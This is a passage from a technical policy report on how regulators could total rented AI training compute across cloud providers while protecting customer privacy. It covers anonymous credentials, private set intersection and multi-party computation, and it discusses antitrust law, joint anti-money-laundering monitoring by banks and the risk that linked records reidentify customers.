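A regulator that knows the number 6 can compute all three tags and find the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It cannot pose as the customer, because doing so also requires the issuer's signature. If a customer registers a false secret or none, its tags won't match any on the regulator's list, and the regulator can ask the provider to follow up. The customer would have to deliver the secret without revealing its name, for example in an encrypted message that a provider forwards.

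The method needs no converter, but it gives the regulator a lasting ability to link the customer's records. The secret works in every scope, past and future, so the regulator could reconstruct the whole history even if tags changed every quarter. Customers could limit this by getting a credential with a new secret each period, though this would make more work for the issuer.

In either arrangement, the regulator, not the customer, must set the scope. Kalos and Bernstein also let users choose their own scope, which suits someone who wants a stable pen name, but a customer trying to avoid a threshold would choose a new scope for each provider.

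### Subsidiaries and borrowed credentials

An issuer that checks only registration numbers will give each subsidiary of a group its own credential, so three subsidiaries will have three secrets and unrelated tags. Pseudonyms based on company numbers have the same problem, and the cryptography does not solve it in either case. With credentials, however, one office rather than every provider investigates ownership. That office could issue a single credential to the parent company and require all its subsidiaries to use it. The regulator would then see one total for the group, but many employees would need access to the secret.

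Credential lending is a harder problem. Suppose the customer in the example uses its own credential at A and borrows a friendly company's credential for B and C. The regulator sees one customer at 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 8.0 × 10^25. Both are below the threshold, so the customer needs only one willing lender to avoid detection.

Credential designers have tried to deter users from lending their credentials. Lysyanskaya and colleagues suggested that the master secret should also be the key with which the user signs legal and financial documents, so that anyone who lends a credential also lets the borrower sign contracts in the lender's name. In *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out that such a valuable key does not always exist. They added a second deterrent, all-or-nothing sharing,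 in which a user who lends one credential gives away all the others too. This raises the work of setting up a pseudonym to about 200 exponentiations for each side, which would hardly matter to a company that sets one up a few times a year.

Both deterrents work only if the lender has something to lose. A shell company created to hold a credential has no contracts or other credentials at risk. A lender can also keep the secret on its own computer and charge a fee to produce tags and proofs whenever the borrower needs them. A TPM would stop the lender from copying the secret but not from providing this service.

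### Loss and revocation

Customers will lose credentials through failed disks, departing staff and theft. Kalos and Bernstein let the issuer reuse its part of the secret when it replaces a credential, so that a customer can keep its pseudonyms. The customer must also reuse its own part, but the commitment hides that part from the issuer. A dishonest customer could therefore report a loss, pick a different part, and show the new credential to C while still using the old one at A and B. The regulator would see two totals, 7.5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

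The issuer could close this gap by asking for a tag under a scope reserved for replacements when it first issues a credential. A replacement credential would have to produce the same tag. The issuer would learn nothing about the customer's tags in other scopes. But this helps only if the customer has kept a backup of its secret.

If a customer loses the secret, the new tag cannot match the old one. Providers that know the customer could file both tags together, as brokers do in the Consolidated Audit Trail when a customer's tax number changes. The issuer could instead keep a copy of every secret, which would make replacement simple, but it could then compute every customer's tags, and the scheme would lose its main advantage over a pseudonym issuer.

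Cancelling the old credential is awkward because the issuer does not know which tags belong to it. Direct anonymous attestation solves part of the problem. As Brickell and colleagues describe, if someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, recipients can detect signatures made with that secret. A provider that finds the number 6 on a public list can compute 4^6 = 2 and refuse the tag 2. This doesn't work if a thief never publishes the secret, unless the owner has a backup and is willing to publish it.

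Expiry dates are a cruder remedy, which Camenisch and Lysyanskaya note a credential can include. If every credential expired at the end of the reporting period, a stolen one would be useful for a few months at most. The issuer would have to replace every credential each period, and check each time that no customer had acquired a second secret.

### Whether the provider needs a name

With credentials, a provider could in principle serve a customer without knowing its legal identity. The customer would prove that it had passed the issuer's KYC check and was not based in a country of concern, and reveal nothing more. An employee at A could not leak the customer's name, and a thief who stole the lists of all three providers could match the tags but not learn which company they belonged to.

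Large customers would find it hard to stay pseudonymous in ordinary business. A provider that extends credit for an order worth tens of millions of dollars needs a company it can sue. The invoice normally carries a legal name and often a tax number, and the bank transfer identifies the payer. Chaum's untraceable payments would hide the payer, but a cloud company is unlikely to accept them for orders this large. Conversations between the customer's engineers and the provider's sales staff can also reveal who the customer is.

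The US export rule on remote access requires chip sellers to ask foreign data centers about their know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A data center that knew its customers only by their tags would struggle to answer, unless the authorities accepted the issuer's check in place of its own.

If customers were anonymous, the regulator would also have nobody to question when a total passed the threshold. For such cases, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya offer an optional feature called anonymity revocation, which lets a designated manager uncover the identity behind a transaction under conditions the user specifies in advance. It does not cancel the user's credential. In a compute scheme, that manager could identify customers whom their own providers could not.

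A provider that knows the customer's name can detect a lent credential. The issuer can include the customer's LEI in the credential, and the provider can require the customer to reveal it along with the tag. If the LEI doesn't match the company that signed the contract, the provider refuses the tag. The regulator still receives only the tag and the FLOP figure. A front company that signs the contract itself and passes the computing power on would get through this check, because its name and credential match.

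A provider cannot compute a tag without the customer's secret, so tags, unlike OPRF pseudonyms, require the customer's cooperation. A customer could therefore stay out of the regulator's file by saying it had lost its credential. To prevent this, the rules would have to make providers stop service when a customer reaches the reporting floor, until they receive a valid tag.

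## Comparing customer lists with private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI), which Egan and Heim suggested for sharing information among cloud companies, lets providers compare their current customer lists without a lasting code. The providers compare the lists under temporary secrets, obtain the kind of result they agreed on in advance, and delete the secrets. Keyed pseudonyms and scope tags, by contrast, leave a code in somebody's records, and anyone who later obtains the key or the customer's secret can link that code to others.

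Comparisons between providers may become more important because newer training algorithms need much less communication between chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these algorithms make it significantly more feasible to run parts of one training job in parallel at different providers. A provider might notice how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. But the developer can probably disguise the pattern, and detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

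### Matching two lists

The simplest protocol uses the arithmetic of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public channel. *DP-PSI* (2022) calls this protocol a classical technique. Each provider applies a secret exponent to its own list, and then the other provider applies a second exponent to the result.

This example again uses the powers of 4 modulo 23. Provider A has two customers, whose identifiers hash to 4 and 9, and picks 3 as its secret. Provider B also has two customers, whose identifiers hash to 4 and 13, and picks 5 as its secret.

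| Step | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed identifiers | 4, 9 | 4, 13 |
| The owner applies its secret and sends the results | 4^3 = 18, 9^3 = 16 | 4^5 = 12, 13^5 = 4 |
| The other provider applies its secret | 18^5 = 3, 16^5 = 6 | 12^3 = 3, 4^3 = 18 |

The finished lists are {3, 6} and {3, 18}. The 3 appears in both because the order of the exponents does not matter, so the customer hashed to 4 is the only match. (The 4 and the 18 also turn up in other cells of the table, but only because this group has just eleven members.)

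Provider B never sees the number 9, only 16. However, this disguise is weaker than the blind in the OPRF, because A uses the same secret for its whole list. If B guesses that 18 and 16 came from 4 and 9, it can find that the exponent 3 turns 4 into 18, then confirm that 9^3 is 16. Finding the exponent is impractical in a full-sized group. The protocol depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that someone who sees g^a and g^b cannot practically distinguish g^(ab) from a random member of the group. A large quantum computer would break this protection too.

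Providers could run PSI on pairs of internet addresses from their logs rather than on company identifiers. If a cluster at A sends large amounts of data directly to a cluster at B, both providers' logs contain the same pair. The match could reveal the connection even if a different shell company rented each cluster. A developer could avoid the match by relaying the data through a third server.

### What the result reveals

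Provider A can tell which of its customers matched because B returned the 3 and the 6 in the order A sent the originals. If B shuffles them first, A learns only the number of matches, which here is one. This version is called PSI-cardinality.

PSI-sum adds up amounts attached to the shared entries. *PEPSI* (2023) explains how it could work for advertising. A company that buys adverts through Google wants to know how much an advert's viewers later spent. The protocol matches the viewers with card transactions and reveals the total, but not who bought what. Some versions also reveal the number of matches.

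That total adds up compute across all shared customers, but the regulator needs a separate total for each one. Suppose A and B share four customers that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP each. PSI-sum gives 1.2 × 10^26, the same figure as for the customer in the example, although none of the four is near the threshold.

The basic protocol also reveals the length of each list. When A sends two numbers, B learns that A has two customers above the reporting floor. Providers can hide this by padding their lists to a fixed length, say 500, with random numbers that match nothing.

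### From two providers to ten

Ten providers form 45 pairs, which software can easily compare. But if each comparison reports only whether a customer's total across the pair exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the comparisons cannot detect the customer in the example, because no two of its providers reach that total together.

If the comparisons reveal the shared customers instead, B will find the same company in its matches with A and C. Someone could then add up the three amounts, but three competitors would know where the customer buys its compute.

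Ordinary multi-party PSI compares all the lists at once and finds entries that appear on every one. A customer that rents from three of ten providers would never show up. Over-threshold multi-party PSI fixes this by finding entries that appear on at least a chosen number of lists, which for compute would be two. (The threshold in the name counts lists, not FLOP.)

A common way to build it uses straight lines, as in the earlier method for splitting the issuer's key. The providers use a shared key to turn each identifier into the slope of a line that equals 0 at x = 0. Each provider then reports the line's value at the x position assigned to that provider. If a customer's slope is 3 and A, B and C have positions 1, 2 and 3, they report 3, 6 and 9 modulo 11.

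A collector, which does not have the key, extends the line through two reported points back to x = 0. For A and B, that gives 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, which means a match. If B had reported a different customer with slope 5, its value would have been 10 and the result would have been 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, or 7 modulo 11, which is not a match. With a modulus this small, one unrelated pair in eleven would match by chance, but real systems use a modulus large enough to make that negligible.

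Because all the providers hold the key, a provider that obtained the collector's file could test guesses against it. The providers can avoid this by having outside key holders compute the values through an OPRF, but this reintroduces something like the pseudonym issuer.

Providers can also extend the Diffie-Hellman protocol so that only the regulator sees the result. Each list passes through every provider, which applies its secret, shuffles the entries and sends them on. Suppose C's secret is 2:

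- A's list: A turns 4 into 18, B turns 18 into 3, and C turns 3 into 9.
- B's list: B turns 4 into 12, C turns 12 into 6, and A turns 6 into 9.
- C's list: C turns 4 into 16, A turns 16 into 2, and B turns 2 into 9.

The regulator receives the code 9 three times, each with a FLOP figure that only it can decrypt, and adds the figures to get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Once the providers delete their secrets, nobody can compute the code for a guessed company. This gives the regulator a pseudonym for one period without an issuer or a converter. However, the comparison stops if even one provider refuses to take part or has a system failure.

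### Revealing only whether a customer passed the threshold

A regulator that should not see the totals needs secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Suppose three independent organisations each run a server. Every provider splits its figure into three random-looking shares and sends one to each server. In units of 10^24 FLOP and modulo 1,000, the customer in the example could produce these shares:

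| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 310 | 250 | 480 | 40 |
| B's figure | 720 | 105 | 210 | 35 |
| C's figure | 95 | 640 | 310 | 45 |
| Total | 125 | 995 | 0 | 120 |

Each server adds up its own column, which requires no messages between the servers. The three totals together give 120, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but no server can learn anything from its column alone.

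Comparing the total with the threshold takes more work. The servers convert 120 into shares of its binary digits and compare it digit by digit with 100, exchanging messages at each multiplication. They then combine only the shares of the answer, which is yes.

Before adding anything, the servers also have to match entries from the same customer without seeing the identifiers. They can do this by sorting the hidden entries by identifier, which puts matching entries side by side. A standard method sorts 4,096 entries, enough for ten providers with 300 large customers each, using about 160,000 hidden comparisons. The servers then go down the sorted list, keeping a running total that restarts whenever the identifier changes.

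Circuit PSI protocols use matches in a further calculation while keeping them hidden. *PEPSI* gives counts and sums as examples. The calculation could also test each customer's total, but nobody appears to have published running times for such a test on a problem like this one.

Even a one-word answer can tell a provider about a customer's usage elsewhere. If A learns that its customer has passed the threshold, A can subtract its own 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the customer used at least 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP on other providers. An alert should therefore go only to the regulator, with a way to contact the customer without going through A, B or C.

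### Time and traffic

Published figures suggest that lists as short as those of large compute customers require little computation or traffic. In the version where each list passes through every provider, ten providers with 300 customers each would perform 3,000 exponentiations apiece, which would take each provider about 0.14 seconds at the slower of the two speeds that Lehmann used for pseudonym conversion. At 32 bytes per entry, all the lists together would generate about a megabyte of traffic, not counting the encrypted FLOP figures.

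Tests of more elaborate protocols gave similar results. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) measured the traffic needed to find entries common to all lists. In one test, traffic rose from 1.6 megabytes with four parties to 5.2 with ten and 8.24 with fifteen, or about 0.6 megabytes for each additional party.

The largest relevant test comes from computer security. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) used a week of logs from CANARIE, Canada's research network, to find internet addresses that had contacted at least three institutions. The protocol ran on hourly batches. The slowest batch involved 40 institutions and lists of up to 220,011 entries, and the collector took 438 seconds to find the matches.

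Much of that time goes into trying combinations of institutions. There are 9,880 ways to choose three institutions from 40, but only 45 ways to choose two providers from ten. If the work is proportional to the number of combinations times the list length, matching ten providers with 300 entries each would take about 1/160,000 of the work of the slowest Canadian batch. Starting the software and waiting for the network would probably take longer than the matching.

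*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) tested lists closer to that size, with 10 parties and between 16 and 128 entries each. It also tested five parties with up to 65,536 entries, and the running time grew in proportion to list length. The protocols are traceable, meaning they also reveal which parties hold a shared entry. A regulator would need this to know which providers to question.

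Even approximate matching is practical. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) treats each entry as a point with eight coordinates and counts two points as a match if they are close enough. For two lists of 4,096 points and a narrow tolerance, the protocol sent 112 megabytes. It took 1.8 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and 15.1 seconds at 100 megabits per second. With a tolerance 64 times wider, the same version sent 4.2 gigabytes and took about six and a half minutes on the slower connection, while an optimised version took 43 seconds. Providers could use such a protocol to match misspelled owner names, but it would also produce false matches between similar names.

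Some protocols become slow with very long lists. *PEPSI* reports that a PSI-sum between a list of 1,024 entries and a list of a million can take more than 600 minutes. Advertisers have lists that long, but compute providers with a reporting floor of 10^24 FLOP do not. These providers would spend far more on checking identities and agreeing on rules than on computing.

### Guessed names and missing customers

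PSI accepts whatever entries the parties supply. If provider A suspects that a certain developer rents from provider B, it can hash the developer's LEI, add the hash to its own list and see whether it matches. B cannot notice, because the entry looks like any other random number. Revealing only the number of matches does not prevent this. A can submit a list that contains its one guess and otherwise only random numbers, and a count of one confirms the guess.

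Sending the results only to the regulator keeps A from getting this answer directly. But A could still list the developer with a false figure of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. If A then learned that the regulator had opened an inquiry into the developer, A would know that the developer had used at least 10^24 FLOP at other providers.

Limiting the length of lists, like limiting OPRF queries, does little to protect well-known developers. Requiring proof that each entry is a real customer protects them better. For example, the customer could sign a statement that A may enter its identifier for the current period, and A would prove to the others, without revealing the name, that it holds such a signature for every entry. Researchers call this authorised PSI. The proofs make the protocol more complicated, and A could still collect signatures from companies that only asked for a quote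 or rented a few chips. A customer could also refuse to sign, so providers would have to stop service, as they would for a missing scope tag.

Providers could instead commit to their lists before the comparison. Each provider publishes a hash of its list combined with a long random number, which prevents anyone from working out the list by hashing guesses. The provider cannot later give an auditor a different list, because it would not match the hash, and the auditor can look for entries without a matching invoice. However, the auditor sees the customers' names, and by then A already knows whether its guess was right. The audit deters A only if the penalty outweighs the value of that information to A.

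*DP-PSI* tries to protect the result itself, which the basic Diffie-Hellman protocol reveals exactly. It uses differential privacy, which adds random errors so that no single entry can change the result by much. This suits statistics about many people, but a regulator is looking for one customer. At a common setting, one entry can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. If the system raises a false alarm for 5 percent of customers below the threshold, it can catch at most 14 percent of those whose last entry puts them over the threshold. Errors large enough to hide whether C serves the customer in the example also hide the violation.

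Missing entries are harder to deal with than guessed ones. If C leaves out a valued customer, the usage listed by A and B adds up to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and nothing looks wrong. Signatures and commitments show that the entries are genuine, but not that the list is complete. Only outside evidence, such as invoices or test purchases, can reveal the omission.

A provider with a correct list can still spoil the calculation. If B applies one secret to its own entries and another to A's, nothing will match. A proof like the one the OPRF issuer attaches to its answers would reveal this. In the two-party protocol, A could wait until B has returned A's list and then refuse to return B's, so that only A learns the matches. Rules can make this refusal an offence, and A would gain nothing from it in the version where only the regulator learns the result.

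### Antitrust law

American and European competition laws prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can be part of such an agreement. PSI hides the customers that do not match, but a match can itself be sensitive. If provider A learns that a customer also rents from provider B, A might offer the customer a discount to win the rest of its business, which would benefit the customer. But A and B might instead agree not to undercut each other.

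In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would probably not raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim found some hope in this statement, but it gives compute providers only limited reassurance. The agencies reasoned that threat information is mostly technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. A list of large customers with the amount each one bought is close to the information they considered sensitive.

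Egan and Heim therefore recommended that the Department of Commerce work with both agencies to publish guidance, and noted that Congress could protect the sharing by law. Congress protected the sharing of cyber threat information in 2015, with an antitrust exemption originally due to expire in 2025. In December 2024, after Egan and Heim wrote, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them at the time. Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on linking compute customers.

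The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply to information exchanged through a third party as well as directly. They would therefore still apply if a neutral company collected the customer lists and passed the matches back to the providers. The guidelines do recognise safeguards, such as an independent trustee that keeps sensitive data away from the people who make commercial decisions.

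A competition authority would probably care more about what the result reveals, and to whom, than about the encryption. Providers that receive the names of shared customers learn something about their rivals, even if the protocol protects the rest of the list. If only the regulator receives the result, the providers learn almost nothing about one another. They would also be in a safer legal position if a law required them to take part than if the largest cloud companies arranged the comparison voluntarily.

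### Joint monitoring by banks

Banks have the same problem as cloud companies, because money launderers spread their transactions over several banks and each bank sees only its own part. Two countries have tried large-scale joint monitoring, and neither appears to have relied on PSI.

In the Netherlands, ING, Rabobank, ABN AMRO, Triodos Bank and De Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. According to *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020), it would look for unusual payments between the banks, starting with corporate clients. TMNL screened the banks' transactions centrally rather than comparing them under encryption.

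TMNL ended because of a legal conflict rather than a technical failure. In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that the arrangement did not comply with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). That July, the banks decided to close it and explore a model that would work under the new law (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), by the consultancy Projective Group, suggests that the same legislation offers more room for partnerships that share information, so a narrower successor may be possible.

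Dutch researchers worked on encrypted methods alongside TMNL. Van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers describe a project in which ABN AMRO, Rabobank and the research organisation TNO studied whether MPC could detect money laundering across banks. ABN AMRO reported good initial results on synthetic data (invented transactions that resemble real ones). The work grew into an alliance that, according to TNO (2023), also included De Volksbank, TMNL and the mathematics institute CWI. TNO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the banks exchange only encrypted data during a calculation and can read only its output. This is close to what a compute scheme needs. However, good results on synthetic data do not show how well the method works on real customers, some of whom are trying to avoid detection.

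Singapore gave its banks legal permission to share information through a central platform called COSMIC, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and six large banks launched in April 2024. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* explains that banks may share information about a customer who shows enough warning signs of certain financial crimes, such as the misuse of companies. Participation is voluntary. COSMIC does not attempt to hide identities from the other banks, because a bank that receives a warning has to know which customer it concerns.

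In COSMIC's first year, its information led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped detect two suspicious networks, according to a Financial Action Task Force assessment reported in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026). The task force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended expanding the platform. The closures show that banks act on information from their competitors, but we can't tell from them how many of the accounts belonged to criminals.

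MAS plans to add more banks and types of crime within two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS wants to balance wider sharing against undue "de-risking", in which banks drop customers because serving them seems too risky. Cloud companies that learned of a rival's suspicions might also drop a developer that had split its orders for innocent reasons.

A separate Singaporean trial combines transaction data from five banks so that AI models can look for signs of scams. The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning* reports that the banks hash the account numbers, that only the contributing bank can identify an account, and that MAS will delete the data afterwards. The report does not mention whether the hashes use a secret key. Without one, anyone could work out the account numbers by hashing guesses, as with tax numbers. In November, The Straits Times'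 *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reported that the trial was still under way and that MAS would begin designing a permanent system, including its governance, in early 2027.

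## What a linked record reveals about the customer

The entries under each code stay in the regulator's file even after the providers delete their temporary secrets. The example customer's entries show three providers, three amounts and a set of dates. Someone who knows the industry may recognise the customer from those facts without breaking any encryption.

### How many companies it could be

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only 12 developers made them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19. The estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The list runs to mid-2025, and many of its estimates are rough.

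The group is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies would be smaller because one developer usually trains several models.

Not all of those companies rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies with large fleets of their own. OpenAI's compute is estimated at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, that fleet would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A pseudonym with that much rented compute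 could belong to only two or three companies.

More customers are near the threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers used about 6 million of them. The customer in the example needs about 10,000 for a year, so the remaining 10 million could in principle serve a thousand customers of that size. The real number of such customers must be much lower, since companies such as Google and Meta use many of those chips for their own products.

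### From thirty candidates to four

Suppose provider A has 30 large customers, provider B has 20, and four companies rent from both. A thief has the regulator's file and both customer lists. Without linkage, a report from A could concern any of A's 30 customers. If the same pseudonym also appears in a report from B, the customer must be one of the four that rent from both.

Public news can narrow the choice further. Suppose one of the four announced a contract with B in March, and B's entries under the pseudonym begin in March. If each of the other three had a 1-in-12 chance of starting with B that month, the odds are 4 to 1 (80 percent) that the record belongs to the company in the news. If that company's known size also fits the record, and each of the others had only a 1-in-5 chance of fitting, the probability rises to 95 percent.

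The thief needs both customer lists to know which four companies to consider. For large developers, much of that information is public. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. A very large record with entries from Amazon and Google would therefore point to Anthropic.

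A combination of suppliers reveals less about smaller customers. By Epoch AI's count, five companies hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and four of them are major cloud companies. There are only 11 ways to choose two or more of those four. If 100 customers were spread evenly over the 11 combinations, about nine would share each one.

Readers can quickly identify a customer even when a record omits its name. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia attributed a meaningful amount of revenue to "one AI research and deployment company" that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words and almost certainly uses more Nvidia compute through the cloud than any other developer.

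### Evidence from other linked records

Researchers have measured the same effect in much larger datasets about individuals. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) used 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by hour and nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points of time and place were enough to single out 95 percent of them. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people. Four purchases singled out 90 percent, and knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of reidentification by 22 percent on average. A FLOP figure in a compute report adds identifying detail in the same way a price does.

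Both studies measured whether a record was unique, not whether its owner could be named. Narayanan and Shmatikov went on to identify owners in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Netflix had released film ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within 14 days were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They then compared the file with public reviews by a few dozen users of a film website, and found two whose Netflix records they could identify with high confidence.

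Nobody appears to have published such a study of cloud customers. Singling out one customer among hundreds takes fewer facts than singling out one among a million. But each customer has only a handful of entries, and outsiders know its contracts and approximate capacity rather than exact amounts.

### Training runs and suppliers

A thief who identifies the customer also learns about its business. If A's entry of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP covers 60 days, its 29 million chip-hours are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s running day and night. At $2 per chip-hour, close to the price of one-year H100 rentals in 2024, the customer's 86 million chip-hours across all three providers cost about $170 million. A rival that sees a large rental end may guess that a training run has finished and a new model is coming.

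A customer's total compute for a period does not show how much went to research and training and how much went to serving users, so a guess based on the total can be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. The job details that Seferis and Fist's algorithm uses would show the split.

A linked record makes it easier to see when a customer changes providers. If provider A's entries shrink over several periods while provider C's grow, the customer is probably moving its work to C. Some cloud companies are publicly traded and depend on a few very large customers, so an official who saw the change before investors did could profit from it.

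The record also shows how much a customer depends on one provider. In the example, provider C supplies 37.5 percent of the total. A customer with 90 percent at one provider would be in a weak position to negotiate its next contract, and a hostile government would know whose data centers to attack or disrupt.

Outsiders can already estimate some of what a linked record would reveal. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or about 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated total. But that total comes mainly from a leaked memo about Anthropic by its competitor OpenAI, and the 90 percent interval runs from 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100 equivalents. A regulator's file would give a single figure instead of a range, updated every reporting period.

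### Following a customer to its next pseudonym

An observer can sometimes link a customer's old and new pseudonyms by comparing usage, even though pseudonyms expire to stop anyone from reading the customer's whole history. Suppose a customer's entries at A, B and C are 4.0, 3.5 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in one period, and a new pseudonym has 4.2, 3.4 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the same providers in the next. If no other new pseudonym has a similar pattern, the observer can join the two records without any key. Records would be even easier to join if a rental of 20,000 chips stopped at midnight on 31 December under one pseudonym and started a moment later under another.

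Each successful match makes the remaining ones easier because it removes a candidate. If the observer learns the customer's name, they can connect it to the records from every period in the chain.

Long contracts keep these patterns stable. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. The amount of compute a customer uses is less useful for matching when it grows fast, and OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Its main suppliers will usually change more slowly than its total compute.

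*Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu et al., 2022) measured how long a pattern of behaviour remains recognisable. The researchers trained a program on the calls and messages of more than 40,000 phone users, including the contacts of each user's contacts. It then picked out the right person in a new set of records without names 52 percent of the time, and 24 percent after 20 weeks. Compute contracts probably change less in 20 weeks than people's calls do, but the comparison is loose because a phone user leaves far more data than a compute customer does.

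### Usage bands

A provider could report a band instead of an exact FLOP figure. Suppose a low band covers 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and a high band covers 10^25 to 10^26. The four companies that rent from both A and B might look like this:

| Customer | FLOP at A | FLOP at B | Band at A | Band at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in the example | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | high | high |
| Q | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | high | low |
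| R | 6 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | low | high |
| S | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | low | low |

In this invented case, every customer has a different pair of bands, so an observer who knows roughly how much each company rents from each provider can still tell all four apart.

These bands are too wide for the regulator. The customer in the example has a high entry at A, B and C, so its total is between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator cannot tell whether it passed the threshold. Bands 10^25 wide would put the total between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^26, which would settle the question, but they would also make customers easier to tell apart. The uncertainty in the total is the width of a band times the number of providers, so it grows as a customer uses more providers.

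De Montjoye and colleagues found that making phone records coarser did surprisingly little to protect privacy. The share of people whose records were unique fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser reduced that share by only about a fifth.

### Delay and shorter periods

Delay makes stolen information less valuable. If providers file six months late, a typical training run of about 100 days will be over before the first report arrives, so neither a rival nor the regulator can use the report to learn about the run while it is in progress. Delay also gives an observer more time to collect contract announcements and news about new models, which can make the customer easier to identify.

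A better arrangement is to send reports to the regulator promptly and delay release to anyone else, including other agencies and researchers. This does not protect against a leak from the regulator.

Shorter periods limit how much of a customer's record one pseudonym links, but they also split the customer's total. With quarterly pseudonyms, the customer in the example would appear as four customers with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each if it used its chips steadily for a year. The regulator could lower its alarm level to 2.5 × 10^25 per quarter, but that would also catch customers who had one busy quarter and stayed below 10^26 for the year. The extra reports would also give an observer more data for linking pseudonyms.

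### Threshold-only answers and noise

With secure multi-party computation, the regulator can learn whether a customer has passed the threshold without seeing the amounts, the dates or the list of providers. This protects the customer better than the other remedies here. But an alert still points to the few companies that could have used so much compute, and the period in which it first appears shows roughly when the customer passed the threshold.

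The regulator must also limit how many thresholds it tests. If it knows that a customer's total is below 2.56 × 10^26 FLOP, it can ask whether the total exceeds 1.28 × 10^26, then halve the remaining range with each new question. After eight answers, it knows the total to within 10^24 FLOP. Each test should need approval, and the software should accept only thresholds written into the rules.

Random noise, like private set intersection, suits totals for large groups better than single customers. In the standard method, the average size of the error is the most that one customer could change the result, divided by a privacy setting called epsilon. If epsilon is 1, a common choice, and a customer could use up to 10^26 FLOP, the average size of the error is 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1 percent of a published total for 300 customers who average 3 × 10^25 FLOP each.

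For a single customer, the same error is as large as the threshold. A regulator that added this much noise to each customer's total would flag the customer in the example 59 percent of the time. It would also have a 20 percent chance of flagging a customer who had used only 10^25 FLOP. A twentieth of the noise would leave the totals usable, but it would no longer hide the difference between 4.0 × 10^25 at A and Q's 1.2 × 10^25. An observer who can join a customer's records across periods can also average them to reduce the noise, cutting the typical error to a quarter over 16 periods of steady use.

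### Whom European data-protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data about people, and most large compute customers are companies, so a company's FLOP total is not usually personal data. But a scheme would process personal data if it added pseudonyms for beneficial owners to detect shell companies, or if it covered a researcher who rents chips under their own name.

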